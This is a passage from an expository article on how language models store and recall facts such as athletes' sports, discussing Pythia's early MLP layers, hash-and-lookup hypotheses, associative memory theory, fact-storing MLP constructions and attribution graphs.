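If the model purely hashes names, the codes of basketball players look random and have nothing in common. A probe trained to predict the sport from some players' codes should then fail on other players until the layer where lookup begins. The team trained probes on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the two-token names, and tested them on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with ten random splits because the dataset was small and the results were noisy.

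The probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Even before the first of the five MLP layers, they were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some athletes have a name token that nobody else in the data shares, so the sport may already be in that token's embedding. Accuracy jumped more between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that layer 5 specialises in lookup to some extent. But the gradual improvement before that rules out the idea that the early layers only hash.

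A pure hash should also process familiar and unfamiliar names the same way, because hashing requires no facts about anyone. To test this, the team combined all the single-token first names and surnames in their data and separated the known athletes from the rest. The MLP layers' output vectors were noticeably longer for known names. A few of the "unknown" combinations were probably real people, but spot checks suggested this mattered little. The difference appeared even in layer 1, which surprised the team because that layer contributes little to looking up the sport. The layer seems instead to help later attention heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete.

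The team was less surprised that the layers are not a pure hash. Even if early layers started out as one, further training would probably make the codes of known names more prominent and easier to tell apart. A model would be wasteful if it used several layers to process names without storing anything about the people who appear most often in its training data.

One result does favour hashing. The four names from the parallelogram can show how far a layer departs from simply adding up their parts. Let m(name) be the output of an MLP layer for that name, and compare the midpoints of the two diagonals:

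d = ‖ [m(Michael Jordan) + m(Tim Duncan)]/2 − [m(Michael Duncan) + m(Tim Jordan)]/2 ‖

If the layer only adds the two parts of the name, d is 0. The team divided d by the distance they measured after replacing Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan with arbitrary unknown names. The result is 0 if the layer preserves the parallelogram completely and 1 if the swapped names are no closer to the originals than arbitrary names are.

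Most of the five layers scored between 60% and 70%, with layer 2 a little lower. Any non-linear layer will break up the parallelogram to some degree, so the team also tested the layers with their weights randomly shuffled. The shuffled layers scored only 20% to 40%, so training has made these layers much better at breaking it up than chance. The results did not change significantly when the team started from unknown names, which fits a hash, since a hash should work on any name. In the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, the score rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

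So the early layers separate names that share a part, as hashing requires. But this does not show that hashing is their only or even their main role, because a layer full of neurons that respond to particular people would also break up the parallelogram.

### The baseball neuron

Most of the computation in these layers is spread over many neurons, but a few neurons have a clear role. The best example is neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), which is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Its activation separates the two groups with a ROC AUC of 89.3%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen baseball player activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport. Guessing would give 50%.

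This is the neuron whose ablation raised the model's loss on baseball players, so the model does rely on it. It acts through attention head L16H20 to raise the score for baseball and lower the score for football.

Under hash and lookup, we would expect to find a neuron for one sport, since the lookup stage could have separate neurons for "plays baseball" and "plays for a team in Chicago". But this neuron partly just amplifies a signal that earlier layers had already produced. The cosine similarity between its input and output weights is 0.456, where 1 would mean the same direction and two random directions in Pythia's residual stream would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Its input weights also partly match the direction that L16H20 reads as baseball, with a similarity of 0.22.

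The team therefore removed the components of the neuron's input weights that lay along its output direction or along two baseball directions used by L16H20. The ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron must also respond to other information that distinguishes baseball players. That information could still be an earlier representation of baseball in a different direction.

The researchers then tested whether the neuron uses information unique to each athlete, as a lookup of individual names would. From each athlete's residual stream vector, they removed the component in the span of all the other athletes' vectors. There were about 1,500 other vectors, so this removed about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. Anything left over would seem to be unique to that athlete. On these remainders, the neuron still reached a ROC AUC of about 60%, which at first excited one of the researchers.

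The team later concluded that the test could not settle the question. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same "plays baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. The other players' vectors then contain the shared direction only mixed with noise, so the space they span may not include all of it. Some of the shared direction remains after the removal, and the neuron can respond to that without any information about the individual player.

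The neuron probably also responds to things other than baseball. In news articles it was active in baseball contexts and, to a lesser extent, for some other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to the word "External" in the heading "External Links" and to the "goal" in "goalkeeping". The team did not study this in detail. "Baseball neuron" is a fair description of how it responds to athletes' names, but a poor description of what it does in general.

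### What survived

The team concluded that single-step detokenization and hash and lookup are both false, at least in their strong forms. It thought its evidence broadly supported a partial version of hash and lookup, though it found this version extremely hard to falsify. In the partial version, the early layers mostly hash, but their output already contains some readable information about the sport, which later layers reinforce considerably.

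Two of the study's three tests of hashing gave evidence against the strong hypothesis, and the positive one established only the weaker claim that the layers break up the parallelogram. The study therefore did not show that language models look up facts by hashing names.

The partial version of the hypothesis fits almost any result. If the probes improve smoothly, one could say that hashing and lookup overlap, and if they improve sharply, that the two are separate. If known names look different from unknown ones, one could say that training has adjusted the hash. To be testable, the hypothesis would have to specify how much of each layer's work is hashing, and nobody has a way to measure that.

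A theorem by Garcia and colleagues suggests that the difficulty is general. They prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory that compares its input with stored examples and mixes their answers, provided that the examples are varied enough and the rewriting corrects for correlations between neurons. Any MLP layer can therefore be described as doing a kind of lookup, whatever it learned to do, so showing that this description fits Pythia's layers would reveal little about how they work. The similarity measure would be more informative, because it determines which names a layer treats as alike.

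### Several steps in other models

Models seem to need several layers to recognise some names. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), who translated a model's internal state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. In layers 1 and 2, the translation described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, and in layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It did not describe Diana herself until layer 6.

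These steps make sense because "Wales" and "Princess of Wales" both mean something without the rest of the name. "Michael Jordan" has no such meaningful part between the single tokens and the whole. The "Princess of Wales" example shows that recognition can take several layers, but we may not learn much from it about the intermediate steps for an ordinary first name and surname.

For common words, most of the recognition can happen within a layer or two. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them in two. They measured how closely the model's late representation of the split word matched that of the whole word. The match was close for some splits but not for others. For instance, the model recognised "poor" from "po" and "or", but largely failed to recognise "error" from "err" and "or".

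These two words end in the same token, so any difference at that token must come from the first half of the word. When Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from a successful word to a failed one, the failed run moved 53% of the way towards the successful word's representation. They also compared words that begin with the same token, such as "folder" and "food". For these words, copying the attention output moved the failed run only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings the first part of the word to the last token, and the MLP combines it with the second part, much as in Pythia.

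However, no single MLP layer was responsible for all of the recognition. Zeroing this layer's output lowered the match from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the previous layer's output lowered it by a similar amount. Across twelve models, recognition took between 1 and 5 layers if the model used rotary position encoding, a way of representing how far apart two tokens are, and between 5 and 10 layers if it had learned a separate vector for every position. Pythia uses rotary encoding, so five MLP layers would be at the upper end of the range these results suggest.

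Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the MLP layer's output by various factors and found that the match changed smoothly, with no threshold. They conclude that the layer does not retrieve a stored entry. This seems too strong, because they scaled the output after the neurons had already fired. If the layer had retrieved a stored vector, scaling that vector would have had much the same effect. Their method also excludes most people's names, since it needs a single-token version of every word for comparison.

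The reason for hashing may be weaker in newer models, whose neurons often multiply two readings of the input. The parallelogram constraint does not apply to such a product. Suppose one reading is Michael minus Tim and the other is Jordan minus Duncan. Their product is 1 × 1 = 1 for Michael Jordan and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for Tim Duncan, but −1 for both Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Usually one of the readings first passes through a smooth non-linear function. With SiLU, a common choice, the four values become 0.73, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.73, so only the real players are still above zero. A single neuron of this kind can therefore separate the real players from the mismatched names, which no neuron in Pythia could do without some earlier scrambling.

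Some recent models contain an actual hash table. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek developed Engram, a module that takes the last two or three tokens, computes a row number from them with a fixed formula, and retrieves the vector stored in that row. Different phrases can end up in the same row, so Engram uses several tables. A gate then compares the retrieved vectors with the current context and suppresses them if they do not fit. A table that uses the full pair of tokens as its key does not confuse "Michael Jordan" with "Michael Duncan" unless the formula happens to give both names the same row.

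Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model that had these tables, the Engram model, with an otherwise similar model of the same size without them. At the last token of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the other model. They take this to mean that ordinary models use their early layers to rebuild what amounts to a fixed table. The Engram model scored 1.9 percentage points higher on TriviaQA and 0.2 higher on PopQA, which both test factual knowledge, and 5.0 higher on the reasoning benchmark BBH. The tables may therefore have helped more by freeing layers for other work than by storing additional facts.

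DeepSeek has since put such tables into a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that they are in blocks 2 and 15, as in the 27-billion-parameter model. In that earlier work, the gates tended to open for fixed phrases and multi-token names.

But not every model uses its tables. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 models, describes how both had similar tables but learned during training to close the gates almost completely. The tables' contribution was always less than 0.85% of the size of the residual stream. The developers' explanation is that the first two layers of the larger model already combined each token with its neighbours before the first table was applied, so the table's noisy entries did more harm than good. Unlike a transformer's layers, these two have a built-in operation that mixes up to four adjacent tokens.

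## Does a table of arbitrary facts have any inner structure to find?

Engineers wrote the formula that picks a row in one of Engram's tables, so anyone can read it. Pythia's five MLP layers learned their lookup procedure in training, and Google DeepMind's team could not recover it, which made them doubt that there was much to recover. They argued that a network storing arbitrary facts has no meaningful inner steps, and that its only full explanation is the table of facts itself. If they are right, better tools for finding features would not help with this part of the model.

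### The argument

The team defines a *pure memorisation* task as one in which known examples don't help with new ones beyond giving base rates. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers hardly helps you work out Donovan Mitchell's team. If half the athletes on a list play baseball, you can guess "baseball" for a new name and be right half the time, but studying the other names won't improve your guess.

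The team then distinguishes two kinds of feature. A *microfeature* describes a single example or a few closely related ones, such as "this is Michael Jordan". A *macrofeature* is true of many examples, such as "the first name is George". The terms come from an analogy with statistical physics, where a microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, and a macrostate specifies only the gas's pressure, volume and temperature.

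A pure memorisation task cannot have a macrofeature that helps to predict the answer, because people could use such a feature to make better guesses about new examples, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. The team excludes "plays basketball", which many athletes share and which predicts the sport perfectly, because the model has this feature only after it has looked up the sport.

Every intermediate state during the lookup must then represent either an irrelevant macrofeature or some combination of microfeatures. The team did find irrelevant macrofeatures in Pythia. For example, "the first name is George" remains present through all five layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but this feature doesn't explain how the model finds a sport. The team argues that the remaining candidates, combinations of microfeatures, have no simpler meaning.

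To see what such a combination looks like, take any neuron, run the network on every athlete and write down the neuron's activation each time. The result might be

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

with one term per athlete. On these inputs, the list describes the neuron exactly. The output of a layer is a sum of such lists, and so is the output of the network. Here is an invented example with three neurons and four athletes, where each number is the amount that a neuron adds to the score for basketball over baseball:

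| | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | Babe Ruth | Aaron Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron C | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The sums are positive for the two basketball players and negative for the two baseball players, but no single neuron separates the sports. Neurons A and C do not distinguish Duncan from Judge, and neuron B is higher for Ruth than for Jordan. Training only has to find lists that add up to the right answer for everyone, so no individual list has to make sense on its own.

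A circuit in the usual sense needs meaningful nodes, so the team concludes that pure memorisation has no circuit to find except the trivial one that writes out the whole table.

The weighted lists can't establish this on their own, because they exist for any network with a finite set of inputs. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a network that classifies the 70,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, where one can also list a neuron's activation on every image. But if the high numbers all belong to images with a vertical edge on the left, "vertical edge on the left" is a much better description than the list. The argument therefore depends on the claim that no better description exists for arbitrary facts. The definition of pure memorisation rules out only better descriptions based on what athletes have in common. A state can also be meaningful because of its role in a procedure.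 For example, the athletes whose names lead to row 4,017 of a hash table may have nothing in common, but it is easy to explain what the row number is for.

The argument also allows for a network with a separate neuron for each athlete. Each neuron would have a clear meaning, but together they would be equivalent to the table.

### How long is the table?

With 1,500 athletes and three equally likely sports, there are 3^1500 possible tables. Picking out one of them takes

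1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,377 bits

or about 300 bytes, if the reader already has the list of names. Nearly all of these tables are *incompressible*, which means that no description of them is much shorter than that. There are simply too few short descriptions to go round. Fewer than one table in 500 has a description that saves even ten bits. Uneven base rates help a little. If half the athletes played baseball and a quarter each of the other sports, the table would need 1.5 bits per athlete, or 2,250 bits in total.

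The five MLP layers are far larger. Each has two matrices of 2,560 by about 10,000 weights, or about 52 million weights per layer and 262 million in all. That is around 110,000 weights for every bit of the table, though most of them presumably have other uses, since these layers also process everything else the model reads. The length of the table cannot explain why nobody can read the layers, because a mechanism that stores 300 bytes could be very simple or extremely tangled.

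Because the table is incompressible, no explanation using much less than 2,400 bits could let a reader derive all 1,500 sports, but there could still be a short account of how the network gets from a name to the right entry. Nobody can compress the numbers in a telephone directory very much, for example, but "the names are in alphabetical order" fully explains how to find one.

The team considered one such account, in which trained networks resemble *bagging*, a technique that adds up the votes of many weak classifiers. Suppose that 10,000 neurons each favour the correct one of two sports 51% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority would then be right for about 98% of athletes. This would explain why the layers succeed, even though no single neuron would be meaningful. The team did not pursue the idea because it saw no efficient way to search through such hypotheses.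 It was also unsure what use such an explanation would be without meaningful intermediate steps.

### Real facts follow rules of thumb

Few real facts are entirely arbitrary. Google DeepMind's team calls the more common case "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but one has to memorise "children". Similarly, a surname can hint at which sport someone plays, because it can suggest where their family comes from and some sports are more popular in some places. Such a task does have macrofeatures, so it makes sense to look for them inside the model, though the exceptions would still require pure lookup.

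Even with hints, the model has to memorise most of the table of athletes' sports. A probe got about half of the athletes right before the first of the five layers. If the hints gave every athlete's true sport a 50% chance and the other two sports 25% each, 1.5 of the original 1.58 bits per athlete would remain to be memorised. The probe would also reach 50% if the hints settled the sport for a quarter of the athletes and didn't help with the rest, which would leave three quarters of the table to memorise. Surnames that only one athlete has may explain some of the probe's success, so the hints could help even less than this.

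Models do rely on such hints. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, note that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts from earlier studies of recall, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model had probably relied on surface hints for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorised the facts.

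To study hints separately, they invented people, since a model cannot have memorised facts about them. They kept an answer if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question and a hint could account for it. They then corrupted the subject and restored one part of the network at a time, much as Choe and colleagues later did. For memorised facts, the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token clearly mattered most. For answers based on hints, no position stood out, and the answer seemed to come from MLP layers at the end of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 80% for memorised facts and by 40% for guesses. Geva and colleagues had measured 60%, which lies between these figures, perhaps because their prompts included both.

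The study tested GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, and its filters can detect only that a hint was available, not that the model used it. If the result holds more widely, it partly supports Google DeepMind's argument, because rules of thumb would use a different path through the network and the MLP layers at the name would be doing something closer to pure memorisation.

Another kind of regularity is the correlation between attributes. For example, a player's team determines his sport, so anyone on the Lakers plays basketball. If there are 90 teams, 30 in each sport, an athlete's team takes log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 bits and the sport takes 1.6, so storing them separately takes 8.1 bits. A model that stored only the team and derived the sport from it would save a fifth. The team would then be an intermediate step with a clear meaning, even though nothing about the athlete's name predicts the team.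 The test with nine facts about Michael Jordan showed no sign of this in Pythia, since mostly different neurons mattered for each fact.

### Memorised answers can depend on a rule

The argument assumes that a network can memorise without representing irrelevant macrofeatures. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a network that used them anyway. They trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition, with 5% of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. To reproduce every training answer, the network had to learn addition and also memorise 2,000 exceptions.

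The network learned addition first. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sum for nearly all of the corrupted examples, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about step 5,000. At the end of training, it still computed the true sum before producing the memorised answer. When Du and colleagues translated the residual stream into tokens after the second-to-last layer, they found the first digit of the true sum for about half of the corrupted examples, and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

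In another task, the network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. For some questions, the training data gave a random person instead of the correct one, and the network memorised that wrong answer. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the intermediate person, such as Drew, from the residual stream, the network became worse at giving the memorised answer, even though a plain table could map the question to that answer without involving the intermediate person. Its performance fell less than on new questions that it answered by reasoning.

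Du and colleagues also looked at how individual neurons changed in the addition task. In one example, the network had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. Before memorisation, one important neuron was active for sums between 2000 and 4000 and between 7000 and 9000, with an activation of 2.07 on this example. Afterwards it still followed roughly the same pattern, but its activation on this example had dropped to 0.18. They call these local deviations from an otherwise regular pattern "outlier heuristics".

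In this network, even a memorised answer passes through intermediate states that a person can understand. But the rule was already there, since 95% of the examples followed it. No comparable rule links athletes' names to their sports. The dents also seem as arbitrary as the wrong answers. A neuron falls silent for 3536 + 4028 only because the training data contained the wrong answer 6108.

### How one network can store both rules and facts

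A simple mathematical model shows how one network can combine a rule with arbitrary exceptions. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give a learner many random inputs, each with one of two labels. A hidden linear rule determines the label for most inputs. The rest, the "facts", have random labels. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the random labels.

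A linear model cannot do both well. A very wide network can, even if its first layer is random and only its output weights are trained. Like the hand-built layer of Garcia and colleagues, it in effect compares each new input with every stored example. Let ρ be the overlap between two inputs, which is about 0 for unrelated inputs and 1 for identical ones. The simplest similarity measure that Farné and colleagues consider is

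K(ρ) = a ρ + b ρ²

In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs typically overlap by about 0.01, which squared is 0.0001. The squared term is therefore negligible unless the input is a stored example, in which case it equals b. The linear term adds up many small overlaps, which lets the network learn the rule, while the squared term lets it memorize individual examples. The balance between a and b depends on the neurons' non-linear function. With 10% random labels, ReLU neurons let the learner reproduce those labels almost perfectly and still apply the rule well, whereas a smoother function forced a larger trade-off between the two.

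This short account explains how a network can memorise arbitrary facts without requiring any neuron to have a meaning. The exact results apply only to random inputs and networks with a fixed first layer. In experiments with images, deeper networks that learned their own features handled the compromise better, but the theory does not explain how training achieves this.

### Networks built to store facts

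Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford's Hazy Research lab built networks that store arbitrary facts by a method they understand (*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, 2025), so a legible storage scheme is at least possible. Their networks are gated, like the MLP layers of most current models.

The simplest version stores one number for each pair of items. Applied to names, it gives every name part its own coordinate, and the input x has +1 at the first name and −1 at the surname. The network computes

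f(x) = Σ_p ReLU(x_p) · (A x)_p

For "Michael Jordan", ReLU keeps the +1 at Michael and changes the −1 at Jordan to 0, so only Michael's row of the matrix A affects the output. That row gives A[Michael, Michael] − A[Michael, Jordan]. If the designer sets the first of these entries to 0 and the second to minus the number to be stored, the network outputs exactly that number. A is the table, with a row for each first name and a column for each surname.

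The vectors inside real models are not this tidy. To handle the general case, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate's weights at random, then solve for A using one linear equation per fact. This works for almost any set of input vectors if A has at least as many entries as there are facts. Each entry of A then depends on all the facts, so you couldn't learn much by reading the weights one at a time, even though the method is easy to state.

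Storing a whole answer vector this way, one number at a time, would take too many weights. The network does not have to reproduce the answer's vector exactly, however. It only has to give the right answer a higher score than any other. Dugan and colleagues therefore let the first part of the network produce a short code, which a random matrix then expands to full size. The total number of weights grows in proportion to

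(number of facts) × log(number of possible answers) / ρ²

Here ρ is the *decodability* of the answers, a different quantity from the overlap in the Rules-and-Facts model. To compute it, one finds the output direction that best separates each answer from its closest rival, then takes the smallest of the resulting margins. When the answers' vectors are crowded together, ρ is low and storing the facts takes more weights. Apart from ρ, the formula has the same form as the bit count for the athletes' table, so when the answers are well separated, no other method can store facts at a fundamentally better rate.

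In tests, these networks needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024). Ordinary trained networks were still about 20 times more efficient. When Dugan and colleagues kept the two-part design but trained each part separately, the gap fell to about a factor of 4.

The rate at which trained networks grow doesn't show whether they work the same way inside as hand-built ones. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, suggest that their design captures most of the structure that training discovers. As the number of facts increases, trained and hand-built networks grow at the same rate, and ρ accurately predicts the size of both (R² above 0.97). But any efficient design has to grow at about this rate. The layer that Garcia and colleagues built in 2026, which uses random readings of the input, does so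 too, although it contains no short code to expand and its best version needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained network. Since both designs match the growth of trained networks, training could be finding either of them, or neither.

The models in these experiments also differ from real language models. Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of the attention layer before a one-layer transformer would reliably use a fact-storing MLP. Once it did, they could replace the whole MLP with one that stored different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers without further training. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis applies to hand-built layers in one-layer transformers and has yet to be extended to pretrained models.

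### Signal and cross-talk

These designs belong to the theory of associative memory, which dates back to the 1970s. For a name k_i, the mixture of stored answers that such a memory returns is

v_i K(k_i, k_i) + Σ_{t≠i} v_t K(k_t, k_i)

where v_i is the vector of the right answer and K measures how similar two names look to the network. The first term is the signal. The sum is cross-talk, the contribution of all the other stored facts. Recall works as long as the signal outweighs the cross-talk. For well-spread vectors, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer's lead over any rival is at least

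1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

Here F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of dimensions and C a constant. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the cross-talk term. In the experiments, the lead followed the predicted pattern closely (R² of at least 0.97).

The theory suggests why the weighted lists in Google DeepMind's argument might look arbitrary. Nobody knows whether Pythia's layers work like an associative memory. If they do, much of a neuron's output for Michael Jordan is a by-product of storing facts about other people, and these by-products only have to cancel out across the layer. An explanation could then predict when the network makes mistakes without labelling any neuron.

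An associative memory can be built so that each neuron has a label, but this takes many neurons. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, use three neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer. For Marie Curie and Poland, one neuron responds to "Marie Curie" and to "nationality" and writes "Poland". The other two recover the relation and the subject, each from the remaining two items. Each neuron squares its input, so when the network receives "Marie Curie" and "nationality" together, Poland gets a score of 2² = 4 and every other country gets 1 + 1 = 2. With 1,500 subjects and as many answers, this design would need 6.75 million neurons, more than a hundred times as many as Pythia's five layers have. Huang and colleagues chose it to simplify their proofs, and they mention that overlapping vectors allow far more compact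 designs. Training a model to store many facts would therefore tend to favor designs without labeled neurons.

### The integer-pair experiments

Google DeepMind tested its argument by training toy models to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, so that names could not hint at the answers. The team knew all the data and could generate as much as it liked. In its summary of the athlete study, the team reports that these models were no easier to interpret than Pythia and that it found neither sparse activity nor meaningful intermediate states. The published study omits these experiments. When readers asked about them, the team said it had run several and left them out because the results were uniformly negative.

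An unpublished result like this is very weak evidence, because outsiders do not know how large the networks were, how the team trained them or what methods it used to examine them. Even full details might not settle the matter. The Stanford design with random gates can store a table of integer pairs perfectly, and its designers can explain how it works in two sentences. Yet someone who searched it for sparse activity or meaningful intermediate states would probably find nothing.

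## What do graphs of sparse features show when a model recalls a fact?

Researchers have also searched for meaningful intermediate steps inside real language models, and since 2025 many have used attribution graphs to do so. An attribution graph shows which sparse features influenced one another and the model's output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current version of the method and applied it to prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

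### Building the graph

The method starts by replacing the model's MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

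JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training is much like that of an ordinary transcoder, but covers all layers at once. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of about 88 active per token.

A cross-layer transcoder makes the graph shorter because its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer, and separate transcoders need a new feature at each layer to represent this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if a model needs several layers to recognise a name, as Pythia seems to, the graph may show only one step.

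When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers, the model chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt by adding every layer's reconstruction error back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier positions) and the factors that rescale the residual stream. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the local replacement model matches the original only on that prompt, because the errors differ from prompt to prompt.

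The only non-linear step left is the threshold of each feature. Everything between two features is multiplication and addition, so the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to the target, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

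h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, likely output tokens and reconstruction errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward trace ends when it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If Ā is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

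B = Ā + Ā² + Ā³ + … = (I − Ā)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output "basketball" gets half its input directly from a "Michael Jordan" feature and half from a "basketball discussion" feature, which gets 80% of its input from the "Michael Jordan" feature. The influence of the "Michael Jordan" feature on the output is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes", usually by hand.

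### Two paths to basketball

The 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths to this answer. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through features for saying the name of a sport, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at Michael Jordan's name and runs through features for discussions of basketball, which raise the score for basketball and lower the one for football. Some groups of features, including the one for Michael Jordan, also affect the answer directly through attention heads.

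This is close to the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues had found in Pythia 2.8B.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the score for basketball but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as one would expect of two parallel paths. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect on the answer.

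However, these tests kept the attention patterns frozen. If the word "sport" changes how strongly some head reads from "Jordan", neither the graph nor the interventions could show it, so the method may make the two paths look more separate than they are. The work on Pythia gives some independent evidence that they are separate, since some heads in that model promoted "basketball" even when the prompt asked for Jordan's country.

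### Inside the node for the name

If the graph explains fact lookup, the explanation should be in the supernode labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities". Ameisen and colleagues grouped its features because they share a role on this prompt, but the features respond to quite different things. Some respond to "Michael", and one in layer 1 already responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan". Others respond to other celebrities, or to both Michael Jordan and unrelated concepts. One fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues write that a complex set of mechanisms seems to supply the information about Jordan, as Google DeepMind's team had observed.

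The feature for the token pair is the easiest to understand. Like Sanderson and Sun's example neuron, it fires only for the full name, and its output vector can point towards basketball. We learn from it that "Michael" and "Jordan" lead to "basketball" because the transcoder has a feature that links them, which is one row of the table of athletes. Babe Ruth would need another feature with different weights, and studying Jordan's feature would not help anyone predict those weights. The feature also doesn't show how the model's own neurons combine the two tokens, because the transcoder has replaced those neurons.

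The mixed features are harder to interpret. The "synergy" feature presumably does not make the model predict basketball in every article about company mergers, so other features must outweigh its effect there. Its effect depends on which other features are active, so "Michael Jordan" is a fair label for the whole group but not for each feature in it. Suppressing the group shows that the model relies on it, but suppressing any set of features that carried most of the information about Jordan would give the same result, however they came to carry it.

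Ameisen and colleagues say their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. A larger dictionary might give Michael Jordan his own features, separate from "synergy". The graph would then be tidier, but also more like a list of names and sports.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that other researchers have studied the mechanisms of a single step of recall in more depth than these graphs show.

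### A lookup table people can read

The graphs can show a lookup clearly when the answers follow rules, as in addition. Given "calc: 36+59=", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. One feature fires when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it activates features for sums that end in 5. Another fires when a number near 36 is added to one near 60. It activates a feature for sums near 92, and 95 is the only number that fits both the last digit and the approximate size.

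Ameisen and colleagues call these intermediate features "lookup table features". The model needs a step like this because the parallelogram constraint prevents a single feature from detecting a particular sum directly from the two numbers.

The interventions mostly had the expected effects. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, keeping the same tens digit but ending in 8, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 plus 9" feature active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the year to 1998.

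There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, but only 100 pairs of last digits. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums, counting both orders, as well as to citations and tables of astronomical measurements. Someone who understands the entry can predict how the model will handle untested sums. In the Google DeepMind team's terms, "ends in 6" is a macrofeature that helps with new examples. No such property links the name Michael Jordan to basketball.

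The "6 plus 9" feature is no better explained than the "Michael Jordan" feature. Each responds to two inputs and outputs a result that the transcoder learned. Addition seems clearer because we already know the rule behind the table, and because a few entries cover many cases.

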